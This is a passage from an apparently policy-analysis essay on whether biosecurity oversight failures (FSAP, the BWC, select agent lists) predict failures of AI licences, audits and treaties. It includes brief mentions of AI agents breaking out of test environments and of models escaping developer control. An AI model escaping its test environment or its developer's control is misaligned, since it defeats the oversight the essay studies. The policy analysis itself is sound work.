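Finally, the failures may be the most useful part of the record. Hatz finds that scholars often turn to nuclear history for warnings, and that a warning can be useful even when the two fields are very different. Her main example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Investigators also traced the causes of failures in biology in detail, whereas nobody can say for certain why a year passed without one. But knowing what to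 avoid does not show which of the many remaining options would work.

### When a failure in biology predicts one in AI

The pessimistic argument holds only if the tool failed in biology, something specific caused the failure, and that cause is at least as strong in AI. The failure alone isn't enough, because AI isn't harder to regulate than biology in every respect.

About a dozen companies have published safety frameworks for frontier models, so a regulator could afford a permanent team of inspectors for each. FSAP could not afford that for 230 entities. The largest training runs also need huge numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide, whereas smallpox vials can sit unnoticed in a cold room for decades. But a thief can copy a finished model's weights much faster than anyone can grow a pathogen.

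Oversight in biology failed partly because of how the rules were designed, partly because of how they were carried out, and partly because of features of biology itself. Anyone who copies a rule also copies the flaws in its design. For example, a laboratory could comply fully with the select agent regulations while working with a dangerous engineered pathogen that wasn't on the list.

Faults of execution occur when people do not carry out a reasonable rule, as when NIH failed to follow up on EcoHealth's overdue report. An AI regulator would repeat this mistake only if it had similar problems, such as too few staff or nobody responsible for sending reminders. Better management can fix such problems, though a new agency will probably have some of its own.

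Whether a cause of failure in biology carries over to AI depends on how precisely one describes it. Anthrax spores survive treatments that kill other microbes, and nothing in software behaves like them. But the spores at Dugway caused trouble because staff tested a small part of each batch and treated a clean result as proof that the whole batch was dead. A clean result is weak evidence in AI too, because evaluators test a model on a tiny sample of the requests it will receive and can miss the few that bring out a dangerous ability.

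A single failure can have causes of all these kinds, as the BWC's lack of inspectors shows. The causes were partly political. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), non-aligned countries pressed for strict verification during the disarmament talks, but Cold War tensions led the negotiators to put the matter off. The treaty's design, which defines weapons by intent, also contributed. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) describes the difficulty of proving intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness. Biology made the problem worse, because vaccine plants and weapons plants look much alike.

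The political cause of the weak record in biology would also apply to an AI treaty, since the United States and China are rivals too. Much of the biological cause would apply as well, because the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Negotiators could avoid the design problem by limiting something inspectors can count, such as computing power, instead of a purpose they have to infer.

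### Five faults and their repairs

| Fault in biology | Is the cause present in AI? | Known repair | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists | Yes: published tests and size thresholds also go out of date | Regulate by risk as well as by name | Canada and Great Britain, for pathogens |
| Self-inspection | Yes: developers run many of the tests on their own models | Independent inspectors with a right of entry | Britain's safety agency, for laboratories; outside audits of AI developers are at an early stage |
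| Rules tied to federal money | Mostly no: private money pays for the largest models | A law that covers everyone who does the work | FSAP, Canada and China, for biology |
| Voluntary coverage | Yes: caution costs a company time and sales | A legal duty, or safety conditions on access to a market | California, for parts of AI safety; the EU has proposed it for DNA |
| No verification | Yes, between rival states | Inspections, and counts of something physical | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties; no AI treaty |

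Canada's experience shows how much a list can leave out. The agents under its strictest rules account for only 0.2% of the laboratory work it regulates, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya. A licence limited to those agents would have missed the rest of the work, though the figure does not show how much of the danger it would have missed. Great Britain has tried a broader rule, under which anyone who wants to modify a pathogen genetically must first assess the risk and submit the assessment to the regulator. Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that this rule still probably misses some dangerous experiments, because it does not cover those that do not use genetic modification. They found little evidence of how well the British rules work, apart from the regulator's own statement that the industry's safety record is "extremely good".

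In its 2010 report on select agents, the National Research Council suggested an easier fix, a database of genetic sequences that deserve a "yellow flag", meaning attention but not a ban. Anderson-Samways and Acharya propose something similar for AI. Evaluators would record the behaviour or unusual training methods that preceded dangerous abilities in past models, and take extra care when they saw the same signs again. This would not catch a completely new danger, but evaluators could add to the list from experience without a year of rulemaking each time.

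Self-inspection is hard to replace because people who are both independent and expert are hard to find. Hatz describes proposals to divide the work between private auditors, who would check a company's management and security under public supervision, and a public body, which would test AI models for the most dangerous abilities. This division makes sense because the results of those tests could help an attacker, so fewer outsiders should see them.

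Tying rules to federal money is the least worrying fault for AI, because few people would copy it. A condition on research grants would barely affect a company that raises its money from investors. This is a reason not to use NIH's methods as a template, but it does not count against reviewing risky work in advance. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires researchers to classify biotechnology projects by risk, with penalties of up to 10 million yuan, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). The law's text doesn't show how strictly officials enforce it, but it does show that a government can regulate research without tying the rules to funding.

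Voluntary coverage has already carried over from biosecurity to AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* examines the White House accord of September 2026 from the viewpoint of someone who negotiated binding agreements for the government committee on foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its word. Their one firm promise is to meet regularly to set standards.

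Other countries could make promises like these binding without waiting for the United States. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members should admit AI companies to their markets only after pre-release tests and independent audits. American rules on DNA purchases could influence foreign suppliers in a similar way. But a developer can avoid such conditions by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use, which requires no market access.

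The case for verification rests on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports. It concludes that inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies and that the lack of them undermined the BWC. New technology cannot replace those powers. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that the AI system President Trump proposed in 2025 cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, although it might help them compare information and trust each other more.

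The pessimistic argument is therefore strongest against voluntary promises, where AI companies already have the same incentives that weakened DNA screening. It is weaker against licences, because other countries have tried ways to fix the main faults of FSAP. The most serious remaining problem is that governments can be slow to repair rules. Taking a decade may be tolerable in biology, but the AI industry could change completely in that time.

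### A useful tool may still be too weak

People who disagree about the record often have different standards in mind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and that a licence halves it. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years falls from about 33% to 18%:

without the licence: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

with the licence: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A supporter could rightly say that the licence prevented almost half of the danger, and a critic could rightly say that nobody should accept the remaining 18% chance of catastrophe over 20 years. To bring that risk down to 5%, oversight would have to remove 87% of the danger, leaving a yearly chance of about 0.26%.

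| Measures in force | Yearly chance | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 33% |
| A licence that halves the risk, but covers developers responsible for only half of it | 1.5% | 26% |
| The same licence covering every developer | 1% | 18% |
| Three measures, each of which halves the risk that remains | 0.25% | 5% |

Extending the licence to every developer lowers the 20-year risk by another eight percentage points without any improvement in the licence. Several moderately good tools can also achieve together what none could alone, but only if they fail for different reasons. If a licence, an audit and an incident report all relied on the developer's account of its model, one false account could defeat all three, and the true risk would be much higher than 5%.

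The example assumes that the underlying danger stays the same, which is unlikely for AI. If the yearly chance doubled every three years as models improved, a tool that halved it would delay the danger by only three years. The delay might be valuable if developers used it to make their models safer. But safety measures can encourage people to take more risks. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which spending on safety sometimes increases the total danger because developers release immature systems sooner.

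A weak record in biology is better evidence that a tool would not be enough for AI than that it would be useless. Even if the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) had prevented half of all serious accidents, those of 2014 and 2015 could still have happened.

### A licence for training the most capable models

The Ban Superintelligence Act, which lawmakers unveiled on 23 September 2026, resembles FSAP more closely than the other American proposals do. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced AI (The News International, *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*). The worst violators could go to prison for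 up to 20 years, compared with five for holding a select agent without registration, and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for a decade.

As written, the bill avoids most of the five faults. It would require a permit and would apply to private companies whether or not they took federal money. The department's head would decide which models count as advanced and could keep updating this "rolling threshold" without waiting a year for a new list.

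The threshold is less clear than a fixed list, though, and clarity is especially important when a mistake could mean prison. The department could reduce this problem by announcing each new threshold some months ahead and exempting training that had already begun. Giving one political appointee sole power over the threshold would also be risky, because a president who disliked the law could have the threshold set so high that no company needed a permit.

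A permit does not solve the problem of self-inspection, since officials could still grant it on the basis of the company's own tests. It also does not reveal a developer who never applies, as the Reedley laboratory shows. Officials might find unlicensed training through records of chip sales or unusual electricity use, but someone would have to collect and check those records.

Anthropic's draft bill deals with self-inspection more directly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a system in which outside evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would regularly review each large developer and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The bill would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company below both figures would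 be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was.

The draft gives the government much less power to stop a company. The department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model could foreseeably soon cause a disaster that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evidence like the faulty procedures and leaks that led FSAP to suspend the Fort Detrick laboratory would probably not convince a judge. A court protects companies from a vindictive official, which is an advantage over the Ban Superintelligence Act, but a licence loses much of its value if officials can act only when disaster is close.

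An AI licence could also be modelled on fields other than biology. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed one based on the charters of national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release. But a charter would last ten years, compared with at most three for an FSAP certificate. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet work out which companies it would cover.

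Congress may not pass any of these soon. In 2023 Anderson-Samways and Acharya noted that FSAP's strict rules had followed terrorist attacks, and that similar rules for AI might not come until after a comparable "warning shot". The break-ins of summer 2026 may have been such a warning shot. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

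In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that the Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin expects winning that many votes to be hard, or to require weakening the rules until they were of little use.

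### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a complete draft treaty that gives a historical precedent for many of its articles. Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". The draft would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to check that members complied.

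The draft's first article follows the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which also opens with a broad promise. But the nuclear treaty limits a threat that already exists, whereas the AI draft is meant to prevent one from ever existing. The draft cites the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for this kind of prevention. The comparison is only partly helpful, because armies had other weapons and gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, while many companies and governments expect enormous benefits from more capable AI.

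The draft differs from the BWC in the two ways that matter most. It includes verification from the start, so members would not have to negotiate it decades later. It also limits training regardless of the developer's purpose, because it is meant to prevent superintelligence from being created by accident. A developer with entirely peaceful aims could still break the limit, and inspectors would not have to prove intent.

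Whether inspectors could enforce that limit depends on the chips. Hatz cites Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and thinks governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance. She also cites Sastry and colleagues, who see two limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and someone who obtains a finished model does not need the chips that trained it. A third problem is that better training methods could let a developer build a more capable model without crossing the threshold. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

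Wasil and colleagues recount that when the United States objected to the BWC protocol in 2001, its ambassador complained that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The same objection would apply to an AI treaty. A treaty that tracked every large shipment of chips from the factory would answer it better than the protocol did, because investigators could look for missing chips without knowing where a secret data centre was. Tracking would not help with chips that companies sold before it began.

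Other treaties show that inspectors are not enough. An opposition group, not inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Members of the chemical weapons treaty cannot refuse an inspection called at 12 hours' notice, yet Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined, and Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. Russia also stopped American inspections under the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries.

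These cases weaken, but do not refute, the claim that verification would have saved the BWC. Inspectors in Iran and Syria gave other governments solid evidence to act on, which nobody had about the Soviet programme until a senior insider defected. Insiders and exiles were important whether or not a treaty had inspectors, so an AI treaty should protect employees who report violations. This would cost far less than a system for tracking chips.

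Participation may be the hardest problem. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory tests, common standards and possibly a UN body, modelled on the IAEA, to verify compliance. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* notes that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign. They set up their own channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The article compares it with the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident, so neither can be sure when to report one. They could agree in advance on a list of reportable events, as Ortega, another author in Hatz's review, recommends for AI developers.

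According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. If they are right and the same holds for AI, a good design is not enough to bring the United States and China into an AI treaty, but it could save years of negotiation once both wanted one.

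### A fair comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power are popular alternatives to biology as templates for AI. Gillum praises both for checking safety at every stage, from designing an aircraft to investigating accidents, and from choosing a reactor site to closing the reactor. Airlines have a far better documented safety record than laboratories, but this doesn't prove that aviation's rules are better.

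A fair comparison first requires a common measure. Regulators can calculate accident rates per flight or per year of reactor operation, but not per risky laboratory procedure. A laboratory regulator could therefore have reduced danger as much as an aviation regulator did without being able to show it.

The frequency of accidents also affects how quickly a regulator can learn whether a rule works. Suppose airlines made 30 million flights a year and one in a million ended in a fatal crash. A rule that halved the rate would reduce crashes from about 30 a year to 15, and the improvement would be clear within a year or two. Halving a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe would mean one event every hundred years on average instead of one every fifty, which no regulator could confirm within a career. Aviation's methods are therefore better suited to frequent small failures in AI, such as agents getting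 out of a test environment, and its record is of little help with the rarest disasters.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect because serious accidents are rare. Some researchers in Hatz's review want AI regulators to adopt the nuclear safety principle that developers must show certain risks are below a fixed limit before going ahead. Nuclear engineers can estimate such risks partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable figures for AI models, and Anthropic has given up its numerical safety margin. The principle could still be useful because it makes the developer provide the evidence, but for now a regulator would judge arguments more than numbers.

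A fair comparison would also include other fields' failures. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Self-inspection and a lack of independence are therefore not unique to biology, so they are more likely to cause trouble in AI too.

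Computer security is another candidate. *Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* argues that fixed lists cannot protect against new pathogens designed with AI. It recommends assuming that an intruder will get in and continually checking everyone inside, as security engineers began to do after defenses around the edge of a network proved inadequate. This is sensible advice for AI developers whose agents have broken out of test environments. But companies still often suffer serious breaches, so anyone who rejects FSAP as a template purely because of its record should also reject computer security.

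Whole fields are hard to compare because they differ in many ways, including money, public attention and decades of experience. Researchers could learn more by studying a single oversight tool across several fields. For example, they could randomly assign announced and unannounced inspections to laboratories, reactors and aircraft workshops, then count the serious problems each kind uncovered. If unannounced inspections uncovered more in all three, an AI regulator would have a good reason to use them, even if it copied nothing else from biology.
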